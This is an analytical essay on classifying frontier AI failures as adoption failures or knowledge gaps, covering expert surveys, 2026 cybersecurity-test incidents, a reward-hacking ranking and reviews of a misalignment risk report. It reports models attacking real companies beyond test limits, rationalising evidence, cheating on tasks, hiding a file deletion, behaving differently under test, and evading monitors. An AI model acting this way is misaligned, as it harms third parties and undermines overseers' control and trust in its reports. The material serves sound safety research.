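The list is also meant to be illustrative. A stage with few problems may be one that researchers have barely explored, so having only four problems under evaluation doesn't mean the field has nearly finished deciding what risk to accept. None of the authors listed a frontier developer as an affiliation, and companies may have privately solved some problems or discovered others. The problems also differ greatly in importance. For these reasons, the 12 in 39 figure doesn't mean that about a third of harms from frontier AI will be adoption failures.

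### What experts agreed on in 2023

An older survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), found much more agreement. It asked experts what "AGI labs" should do, a term that covered companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The researchers invited 92 people, and 51 responded between 26 April and 8 May 2023. About half the respondents worked at AI companies, and most of the others came from universities, think tanks and nonprofits.

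Respondents saw 50 statements, each recommending a practice, and rated them from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, 85% agreed with a given practice and fewer than 5% disagreed. Seven practices won the agreement of 98%, or all but one of the respondents:

- assessing risks before releasing a model
- testing for dangerous capabilities
- commissioning outside audits of models
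- commissioning red teams, meaning outsiders who try to make a model misbehave
- restricting how people can use a released model
- monitoring released systems and how people use them
- reviewing research for possible harms before publishing it

Even the least popular practice, telling other companies before releasing a powerful model, had slightly positive support (0.4). Respondents from AI companies were on average more favourable to the listed practices (1.54) than those from civil society (1.36) or academia (1.16). The company respondents spoke for themselves, not their employers, but their support means developers can't easily dismiss the list as something outsiders invented.

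Schuett and colleagues chose the experts themselves, and acknowledge that they probably favoured people they already knew. People who liked the idea of such a list may also have been more willing to respond. Schuett and colleagues suggest that future surveys include more experts from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, who might have been more critical.

A bigger problem is that the statements were short and general, which Schuett and colleagues suspect raised the level of agreement. They regard this generality as a strength, because others can work out the details of practices that already have broad support. But they write that the "why", "how", and "when" of each practice were still open to debate. The table pairs some of the practices with related questions that Ziosi and colleagues still considered open in 2026.

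| Practice | Average support in 2023 | Question still open in 2026 | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before release | 1.9 | How should test results feed into an estimate of risk? | Conflict |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 | How can tests stay valid as models improve? | Lack of consensus |
| Commission outside audits of models | 1.8 | How much access should outsiders get? | Lack of consensus |
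| Monitor released systems | 1.7 | How can monitoring stay accurate as models and users change? | Conflict |
| Report safety incidents | 1.7 | What counts as an incident, and how can reports lead to fixes? | Poor implementation |
| Treat internal use like a public release | 1.0 | How can companies govern internal use properly? | Poor implementation |

The "poor implementation" tag in the last row is supposed to mean that people already agree, but treating internal use like a public release ranked 45th out of 50 in the survey. Opinion may have shifted since then as companies came to rely on unreleased models, or there may have been less agreement than the tag implies.

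### Agreeing to test without agreeing how

Testing for dangerous capabilities had as much support as anything in the survey, so it is the best place to see what the agreement leaves out. A developer that wants to know whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon still has to make several decisions:

1. What to measure. A multiple-choice exam is cheap, but a model can find the right answers by shortcuts. A trial with people in a laboratory is more realistic, but it is slow and expensive and may itself be dangerous.
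2. How hard to try. Testers may give the model fewer attempts, less computing power or worse tools than its users will have. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 5% of attempts. A tester who tries once will probably see a failure, while a user who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success.
3. Whether to trust a reassuring result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment for governments by a team under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. In experiments, some have performed worse in tests than elsewhere.
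4. What result is acceptable, and what to do if the model exceeds it. Respondents in 2023 broadly supported pausing development if a model proved dangerous enough (1.6), but the survey did not specify how dangerous that was.

Two developers could make different choices at every step and both truthfully say they follow a practice that 98% of experts endorsed. The medical checks that McGlynn and colleagues used left much less room for choice.

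The survey still gives an investigator evidence of what experts thought necessary at the time, even for some of the less popular practices. In 2023 Schuett and colleagues found no public sign that the leading companies had an internal audit team or a board committee on risk, though most respondents thought they should. The White House accord now commits six companies to something similar.

The researchers also held a workshop during the survey, where one participant separated obstacles to working out best practices from obstacles to spreading them. This is nearly the same as the distinction between knowledge gaps and adoption failures. The obstacles to working them out included the lack of criteria for judging tests and audits, and how quickly the field changes. The obstacles to spreading them included competition between companies, antitrust law, and the fear that a written record of known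 risks could be used in a lawsuit.

### Newer evidence on expert opinion

A later survey comes somewhat closer to what an investigator needs, because it covered whether precautions would work. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports how 76 experts rated 27 measures against four kinds of risk, including weapons of mass destruction and disruption of critical services. The experts judged a wide range of the measures effective and technically feasible. They came from several fields, including critical infrastructure and the study of discrimination, so the result doesn't depend only on AI safety specialists. But these are opinions about effectiveness, not measurements, and would count as level C, the lowest grade of evidence, on the scale cardiologists use.

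Agreement may be weaker across borders. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes asking American and Chinese experts what the main risks are and which methods against them are most promising. It predicts "many contradictory responses and no clear majority", but also that views will converge as the risks become more apparent. Because the survey has not yet taken place, this forecast carries less weight than the results from 2023 and 2024. It also concerns the harder question of what would be enough to let AI development continue safely, and people can agree that a precaution is necessary long before they agree on that.

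Experts also largely agree on what to study next, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), but this is partly agreement about what is still unknown.

### Whether the safeguards work

Even a precaution that everyone recommends may not prevent much harm, as the history of beta-blockers before surgery shows. Several leading AI developers have voluntarily adopted the same safety measures, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds only limited evidence of how well these work over the long term. A few months earlier, an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described the effectiveness of current measures as "often uncertain" and said that it varied over time and between uses.

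Attackers now find it harder to get harmful answers out of a model, but they can still sometimes succeed by rewording a request or splitting it into smaller steps. Ziosi and colleagues mention a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. These attacks show that the safeguards could fail, but we can't calculate how often without the number of unsuccessful attempts.

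Developers can combine several imperfect safeguards, but it is hard to say how much protection this gives. Suppose three filters each stop 90% of attacks. One attack in 1,000 gets past all three if they fail independently, but one in ten does if the same trick defeats them all. The true figure could be anywhere between, and it could change when somebody publishes a new trick. This is one reason computer scientists can't yet offer the numerical assurance that regulators often demand in older safety-critical industries.

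Standard tests can also miss a drop in reliability. In one study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers retrained language models to sound warmer. The retrained models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as the original models on standard tests. A developer that relied on those tests could have followed its own policy fully and still released the less reliable model.

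Doubts about how well safeguards work make question 3 hard to answer, as it was for individual infections in the Michigan hospitals. If a developer left out a filter that its competitors used, and nobody knows whether the filter stops 20% or 90% of attackers, nobody can say whether it would probably have stopped a particular attacker.

Developers sometimes have to decide on safeguards without knowing whether a model is dangerous. In 2025, several released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A competitor that got an equally uncertain result and added no safeguards could hardly claim that no precaution was available. It could still argue that the safeguards would have made no difference, and an investigator might be unable to disprove this on present evidence.

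## Applying the test to AI failures of 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google acknowledged that their AI models had entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. These incidents suit the five questions well because the victims were outsiders and Anthropic has published a long account of what went wrong. Two other cases from the autumn are a ranking of AI models by how often they cheat and a critical review of Anthropic's report on the risks of its own models. These are harder to classify, partly because nobody has traced any harm to them.

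### How models under test reached real targets

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can hack. In a typical exercise, called capture the flag, the model gets a fictional scenario, a practice target and a secret to find. Testers usually switch off the safeguards that stop the public version from hacking, to see everything the model can do. They rely on the test environment to contain it.

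In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents involving four versions of its model Claude and seven test runs. One outside partner had built all the exercises. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. One model attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. Another, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. A third broke into outside accounts but stopped after identifying them as real.

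At first Anthropic treated the incidents mainly as a "failure of operational security", a phrase quoted by TechSpot. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had interpreted evidence about their surroundings in whatever way let them continue the task. The test therefore has to be applied separately to the open connection and to the models' behaviour.

### The open internet connection

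For the connection, the first four questions all get a yes.

1. A written standard was in force. SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, tells organisations to monitor and control traffic at the edges of a system. A stricter form of the control blocks all traffic that nobody has specifically allowed. The catalogue also calls for assessments of whether controls are working as intended. The international standard ISO/IEC 27001 lists the separation of test systems from live ones among its controls.
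2. The standard was agreed and sound. US federal agencies have to use the NIST catalogue, which went through public comment before its last full revision in 2020. Nobody needs a randomised trial to know that a program can't attack a company over a connection it doesn't have.
3. Somebody departed from the standard, and following it would have prevented the harm. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.
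4. The standard covered the case. Nobody wrote these controls with AI agents in mind, and in August 2025 NIST announced plans for versions tailored to AI systems. But a rule that blocks traffic by default works the same way whether a person, a virus or a language model is behind the barrier. SP 800-53 even has an optional control for isolated environments in which security staff run suspicious programs to see what they do.

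Anthropic could object that SP 800-53 doesn't bind private companies and that even agencies choose controls to suit the risk. That would be a good defence if Anthropic and its partner had considered isolation and decided against it. But they had chosen isolation themselves and told the models it was in place, so there is no dispute about whether the precaution was excessive. A defender of the strong version could also point out that frontier developers never agreed on a standard for testing hacking skills, but anyone who runs a computer network can fairly be held to network security standards.

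The open connection is therefore an adoption failure on either version. In Reason's terms it was an error rather than a violation, since nobody seems to have left the connection open on purpose. The remedy is more a routine check than a penalty. Before each test, an engineer can try to reach an outside website from inside the environment, which takes minutes.

Responsibility for the failure is less clear. TechSpot mentions a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner. SP 800-53 tells organisations to hold their suppliers to their own security requirements and to keep checking that the suppliers comply, so Anthropic can't pass all the blame to the firm that built the exercises. Anthropic has since set requirements that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

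Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos takes a similar view of the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, arguing in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that 30-year-old security fundamentals still determine the outcome. Sophos has a commercial interest in this view, but his argument is hard to dispute when applied to the open connection.

### Why the other companies' incidents may get different verdicts

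Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. If they got out through a weakness that security engineers already knew how to close, the breakout was an adoption failure. If no competent engineer would have known about the weakness, it was closer to a knowledge gap, although OpenAI could still have added a second barrier.

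The failure also produced enough traffic that someone could have noticed it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that about 1,200 agents that should have stayed isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Question 3 therefore depends on whether they needed a live connection and whether they limited and supervised it well enough, not on whether a barrier broke.

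By September the institute had shown that some of this testing can be done in simulation. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) used other language models to simulate the whole exercise, so nothing the tested model did could affect a real system. But models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so a tester could have a good reason to want something closer to the real internet.

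CNN reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). To classify either case, an investigator would need to know whether someone had left a connection open, as at Anthropic, or the model had broken through a working barrier, as at OpenAI.

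The date matters too. OpenAI confirmed its incident on 21 July, and on 30 July Anthropic publicly encouraged other AI developers to review their own tests. A developer that left a connection open by mistake in October 2026 would have much less excuse than one that did so in January.

### Watching the tests and stating their limits

One of two smaller omissions at Anthropic was that nobody noticed the attacks while they were happening, even though each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The earliest incident dates from January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, after searching about 141,000 transcripts and then going back for some it had missed. If someone had caught it at the time, Anthropic might have fixed the partner's environments before testing its later models in them.

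Anthropic has a reasonable excuse for part of this. The classifiers that ship with its model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, but testers had deliberately switched off such safeguards. That doesn't excuse a failure to monitor the network. In an environment with no internet access, any traffic to the outside signals a problem, so false alarms should be rare. SP 800-53 specifies this kind of monitoring. The omission looks like another adoption failure, though this is less certain because Anthropic's account doesn't make clear what monitoring the partner had.

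More sophisticated monitoring is not as settled. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run, looking for sabotage and extreme recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing in the environment was real.

The other omission is that the instructions didn't state which systems the models were allowed to attack. Human security testers normally agree on this in writing before they start, and a NIST guide from 2008 includes a template for such "rules of engagement". But the guide is for tests on real systems, and the designers of a sealed exercise might see no need to put anything off limits. The answer to question 4 is therefore doubtful, and the omission is an adoption failure only on the weak version, if at all.

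A limit stated in the instructions might have prevented the attack by Claude Opus 4.7, but probably not the one by Mythos 5. Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the test with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. But when Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on a new exercise that could be solved only by going outside the stated limits, the model was willing to do something severely harmful in about 80% of attempts.

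### Models that explained away the evidence

The second part of the case is the models' own behaviour, in which Anthropic identified two problems. It calls them biased reasoning, where a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, where a model keeps pursuing its task even when this could cause harm.

The evidence on Mythos 5 comes mainly from re-running it from chosen points in the incident with changes to the information it saw. Clearer signs that it was on the real internet made it more likely to mention possible harm, but made no meaningful difference to its actions unless they were unambiguous, in which case it stopped. Anthropic also showed separate copies of the model individual results from the incident without the preceding history. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real.

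No written standard described how developers could prevent this, so under the strong version the test ends at question 1 and the failure counts as a knowledge gap. Under the weak version, question 5 remains, and there are two serious candidates for an inexcusable omission.

The first is better training. Anthropic found that adding more alignment training (exercises meant to teach a model good conduct) reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept separate. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved in seriously harmful ways in about 30% of attempts at the replicated exercise, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. That is a real improvement, but a method that still fails this often is hardly a settled precaution. Anthropic could not find a single root cause, and it only suspects that training explains the trend. AISI found the opposite trend at OpenAI, where GPT-6 Astra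 carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than two earlier models did.

The second candidate is better testing before release. Anthropic had already described milder forms of both problems in its published reports on earlier models. But it had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the exercise's limits. Such a test is easy to think of in hindsight, so a critic would need some evidence that people in the field were proposing it before the incidents. Anthropic calls the wider problem of building tests that predict real behaviour an open research question. A company under criticism has a motive to say this, but independent researchers largely agree.

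The models' behaviour is therefore best classified as a knowledge gap. But the earlier warnings make the open connection harder to excuse, because a developer that knows its models can act recklessly has more reason to check the barrier.

The two halves also call for different remedies. Suppose that one test in 1,000 has an open connection by mistake, and that in those tests a model does serious harm as often as it did in Anthropic's replication. (The first figure is invented, and the replication was probably harsher than most tests.) In 10,000 tests, ten would have open connections, and Mythos 5 would cause about eight harmful incidents. Switching to one of the newer models would cut that to three. Keeping Mythos 5 but adding a check that finds nine in ten of the open connections would cut it to 0.8.

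The old precaution is therefore the better choice for testing. It doesn't help after release, when customers connect models to the internet on purpose and the knowledge gap matters more.

Nearly all these facts come from Anthropic itself. METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and its findings could change the verdicts.

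### Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

On 1 December 2026 the safety testing company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public ranking of AI models. Part of it measures reward hacking, which means satisfying a task's checks by a shortcut instead of doing the job properly. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

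Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios several times each and averaged the share of runs in which they cheated.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
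| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

A spread like this has more than one possible explanation. One is that the companies at the bottom skipped something the companies at the top did. That was roughly the case with the tugs, where some owners had working radios and others didn't.

Part of the spread in scores could come from the test. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order near the top is unreliable. But the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too wide to be due to chance.

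A model's cheating rate in one kind of test may be a poor guide to its rate in another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models, in which agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat succeed. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the rest. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five frontier models on hacking tasks in July and all five cheated.

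Detecting cheating is another weak point. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) warns that both human reviewers and AI judges can be unreliable at spotting cheats, and proposes planting known loopholes so that software can detect their use automatically. NIST similarly cautioned that its own cheating figures are detections by its current tool, not an absolute claim about any model.

Cheating also happens outside artificial tests. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints from users about misbehaving agents and labels 217 of them as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the complaints, and they can't show which models are worst, since popular models will attract more of them.

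If most of the gap is real, the leading companies probably have methods they haven't published. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that AI companies learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents, which are seldom detailed enough to be as helpful as they could be. xAI can't buy OpenAI's training methods the way a tug owner could buy a radio from a shop. If only one firm knows about a precaution, its competitors' failure to use it would be closer to a knowledge gap than an adoption failure.

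Different priorities could also explain much of the difference in scores. Two of Google's models scored 8.0% and 62.8%, a gap that can't be due to companies keeping their methods from one another. If Google's engineers already knew how to train the better model when they released the worse one, they may have decided that the improvement wasn't worth the cost or the delay. If they learned how only after that release, the earlier model's score reflects a lack of knowledge. The scores are consistent with both explanations, so telling them apart would require Google's internal records.

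The public evidence doesn't show that the spread reflects an adoption failure. The tracker measures behaviour in tests, so there is no harm to classify yet, and nobody outside the companies can name the precaution that the low scorers took. NIST has called on evaluators to develop and standardise ways of finding and preventing cheating in tests, which suggests that evaluators had no agreed methods at the time. Even agreed methods would help testers more than developers.

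The tracker will still matter in later cases. A developer can no longer easily claim that frequent cheating is unavoidable, or that it didn't know how its model compared. The position of customers has changed even more. A business can choose OpenAI's model without knowing how OpenAI trained it. If a company in 2027 loses important files after giving a model with a very high cheating rate unsupervised control of them, the known precautions would include using another model, restricting permissions and keeping backups.

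Customers shouldn't rely on the ranking alone, because it covers a limited set of scenarios and Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers. Gray Swan does pay for the public evaluations itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. It also keeps its test items private, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass.

### When evidence is "far from adequate"

The last case concerns what a developer has to show before it calls its models safe. In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page report that rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings, which covers models acting against their developer's intentions, as "low". The previous report had rated it "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

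METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

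When the reviewers wrote "far from adequate", they had no equivalent of the building code that a structural engineer can check a floor against. Anthropic's risk reports grew out of its own policy. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), describes itself as practice for obligations the company might later have under that policy. No outside body has specified what evidence is enough to rule out misalignment. Cotra, who works with METR, writes that there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies' claims are too imprecise to verify cleanly.

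The answer to question 1 is no, and under the strong version there was nothing to depart from. The weak version continues to question 5, but no catastrophe has happened, so there is no harm to explain. It is also uncertain whether Anthropic could have produced adequate evidence. If nobody knows how to rule out misalignment in a capable model, the shortfall in evidence is itself a knowledge gap.

Anthropic's own claims do provide a standard of sorts. According to its table of contents, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected is "very unlikely" in these models, and that the models are unlikely to have strong capabilities they can hide. The reviewers' conclusion rests mostly on the models' limited capabilities, so they can agree with the overall rating and still think that Anthropic has not proved the first claim. An overconfident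 claim would be a fault, but a different one from leaving out a known precaution.

The review also has limits. It describes itself as "relatively lightweight" and is based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

A low rating given because a model can't do much damage stops being reliable when a more capable model arrives. Suppose Anthropic used the July assessment to justify giving a much stronger model the same access inside the company, and that model caused serious harm. The reviewers had already warned that the safeguards weren't the main reason for the low rating. Ignoring that warning would be much closer to an adoption failure, even without an outside standard for evidence.

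A second METR review, from November, shows how much easier an investigator's job is with a written threshold. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. An investigator can pursue this by finding the threshold, checking what the policy required once a model had crossed it, and comparing that with what Anthropic did. The investigator would also have to check which version of the threshold applied at the time, because the August report lists an updated threshold among the changes to the policy.

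Outsiders can't finish that work at present. METR disclosed in a companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR saw the evidence and still thought much of it had several plausible interpretations.

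The August report also contains an item that may be easier to classify than anything about misalignment. Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, one of the filters meant to stop misuse, and raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as a result. If Anthropic had promised to keep that filter running and regular checks would have revealed the gap, this was the same sort of lapse as the open internet connection, though without any known victim.

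### Verdicts by component

The confidence ratings are judgements based on the public evidence available in early December 2026. "No verdict" means that an investigator should not yet use either label.

| Component | Verdict | Confidence | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's test environments had an open internet connection | Adoption failure on both versions | High | Proof that someone had checked the isolation properly and the check gave a false result |
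| Nobody noticed the outside traffic during those tests | Adoption failure on both versions | Medium | Records showing that the partner did monitor the network and the attacks evaded it |
| The instructions didn't limit what the models could attack | Adoption failure on the weak version, for Opus 4.7 only | Low | Tests showing that a plain statement of limits would, or would not, have stopped the attack |
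| The models discounted signs that their surroundings were real | Knowledge gap | Medium to high | A training or testing method, known before the incidents, that reliably prevents this |
| OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated environment | No verdict | – | Details of the weakness they used and whether engineers already knew how to close it |
| AISI gave a model live internet access | No verdict | – | Evidence on whether a simulation would have served the purpose, and on how closely staff supervised the test |
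| Meta's and Google's models entered real systems | No verdict | – | Technical reports as detailed as Anthropic's |
| Some models cheat far more often than others | No verdict: no harm, and no identified precaution | – | Publication of a method that other developers could copy, or records showing that a developer had one and didn't use it |
| Anthropic's evidence on misalignment fell short | Not an adoption failure: no harm and no standard for such evidence | High | An agreed standard for evidence, or a later harm that better evidence would have prevented |
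| Anthropic's models may have crossed its early-warning threshold | Possible departure from its own policy, but no known harm | Low | The redacted evidence, and the wording of the policy in July 2026 |

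## Whether the adoption-failure label is premature for frontier AI

Among the cases from 2026, only two lapses in ordinary network security count as adoption failures on both versions of the argument. One could conclude that it is too early to apply the label to frontier AI itself, and that critics should wait until the field has agreed on its own standards. The opposing view is that developers already know enough to be at fault, and that waiting would excuse them for as long as they can put off agreeing on standards.

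### Were recent incidents preventable?

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is the broadest expert statement against waiting. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published it in July after a two-day conference in May. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei, the UK's AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Office. Its summary states that "many recent AI incidents have been preventable with existing methods", and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them.

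The contributors agreed on a list of research priorities, which they call "not a policy document", but they did not all agree on how to rank them. A companion report on AI agents comes closer to a code of practice. It sets out ten principles, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and ensuring people can interrupt it, but some of the practices behind them are much better established than others. The consensus therefore can't serve as the written standard for question 1 and is better treated as expert testimony under question 5.

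The testimony is also less firm than the summary suggests. "Many" incidents in the summary become "some" that were "likely" preventable in the chapter on building safer systems, and "some prominent" ones in the conclusion. The chapter lists the methods that could have helped (prompting, further training, red-teaming and monitoring) but does not match them to particular incidents. We can try this with three that Bengio and colleagues mention elsewhere:

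- In July 2025 an AI agent wiped a software company's files. Restricting what a program can delete is an old principle of computer security, so this looks like an adoption failure.
- People have used AI to make fake nude images of others without their consent. Most closed models from reputable developers refuse such requests, but some commercial services have no effective safeguards. Those services left out a precaution that their competitors were already taking. With open models the problem is harder, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards.
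- In April 2025 OpenAI's tests reportedly missed that its model GPT-4o had become so eager to please that it affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. Researchers later found that Reddit posts about emotional dependence on ChatGPT had risen sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists covered the problem. The signs were public, but that analysis appeared only in 2026, so it is less clear what OpenAI should have known at the time.

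On these examples, "some" is easier to defend than "many", but "some" is enough to reject the view that nobody should use the label for frontier AI yet.

### Borrowing standards from older industries

A second argument against waiting is that the standards already exist, in other industries. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, apply methods from nuclear power and aviation to AI. They complain that developers' safety policies mostly ignore the literature on risk management and depart from its norms without a clear reason. Under their proposal, a developer would work in this order:

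1. Set a limit on risk, such as a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.
2. Describe step by step how that harm could come about, and work out which test results would show that a model had become dangerous enough to need safeguards.
3. Decide how strong the safeguards must be at each level of danger.
4. Stop development if the safeguards fall short.

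In one fictional example, a model that scores 60% on a hacking test triggers a specified level of security, which keeps the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. Campos and colleagues also want companies to organise themselves as older industries do. One manager would be responsible for each risk, a separate senior officer would challenge that manager's decisions, and internal auditors would report to the board.

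In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (first appeared December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues turned this proposal into 65 criteria and scored 12 companies' frameworks against them. Two researchers did the initial scoring, from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and two others checked it for consistency. Frameworks scored higher for saying a company "will" do something than for saying it "may". The "best combined" column shows the score a hypothetical company would get if it matched the highest-scoring company on every criterion.

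| Part of risk management | Median company | Highest company | Best combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides, and who checks them | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Identification: finding out what could go wrong | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysis: setting limits and measuring risk against them | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
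| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

Stelling and colleagues suggest that the low governance scores may reflect an "adoption problem", because banks, airlines and nuclear plants have long had risk officers and audit committees. They suggest that the low analysis scores may reflect an "innovation problem", because the methods may not exist yet. This distinction is close to the one between an adoption failure and a knowledge gap, and the table fits it fairly well. In governance, the median company scores 55 points below what its competitors have collectively managed. In analysis, the gap is only 22 points, but a company that did everything its competitors have collectively managed would still miss 61% of the marks.

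But a low combined score doesn't always mean the methods are missing. All 12 companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, and they could make that promise without any new science.

Stelling and colleagues read only the companies' published frameworks, so the median score of 18% does not measure the share of necessary precautions that companies take. A careful company that publishes little would score badly. They checked whether a framework described a process but could not check whether the process was any good. They also call their criteria an "aspirational benchmark". Three of the six researchers had helped write the proposal behind the criteria, and their organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic's score is for a version of its framework that it replaced in February 2026. The new version dropped the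 company's promise to pause development unilaterally.

The main reply to the borrowed-standards argument, as with hazard and operability studies, is that the older methods suit systems with known limits, which a general-purpose model lacks. To estimate the chance of a reactor accident, engineers start with the damage they fear and work backwards through the combinations of broken pumps, human errors and outside events that could cause it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that nobody can list and bound the ways a general-purpose model might fail. It adds that Europe's Code of Practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, although experts do not agree on what that is. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, thought AI researchers had neglected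 safety engineering but also saw major limitations in applying it to AI.

Supporters of borrowing largely accept this. Papadatos and Murray, who worked on both the proposal and the scoring, also co-wrote the workshop paper. Campos and colleagues concede that current methods can't rigorously show that a given set of safeguards keeps risk below a chosen limit. The reply is therefore strong against the second and third steps of their proposal, but much weaker against the organisational measures, since a board can appoint a risk officer without a list of every way a model might fail.

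Whether a risk officer would have prevented a particular harm is a separate question. *Unsafe at any AUC (2026)* notes that researchers have not yet fully established how far audits and red-teaming reduce risk. To call a missing audit an adoption failure, an investigator would need evidence that an auditor would probably have found the problem and that the company would have acted on it.

### Who gains if the rules stay unwritten

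The third argument against waiting is that if a company can commit an adoption failure only by breaking a written standard, the whole industry benefits from not writing one. The tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper* had the same incentive. A single company can also protect itself by keeping its own promises vague.

Stelling and colleagues found changes that fit this pattern. One version of Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–24 pace as an example. The next version compared the pace only with "historical rates". If progress became 2.1 times as fast, an outsider could have argued under the earlier version that the model had crossed the threshold, but the later version leaves much more room for dispute. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version,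 from August 2025, left those thresholds out.

These changes don't prove a motive. A company may learn that a threshold was badly chosen, and it may keep a stricter one internally. But neither company explained its changes clearly, so outsiders can't tell whether the changes improved the safety policies or only weakened them.

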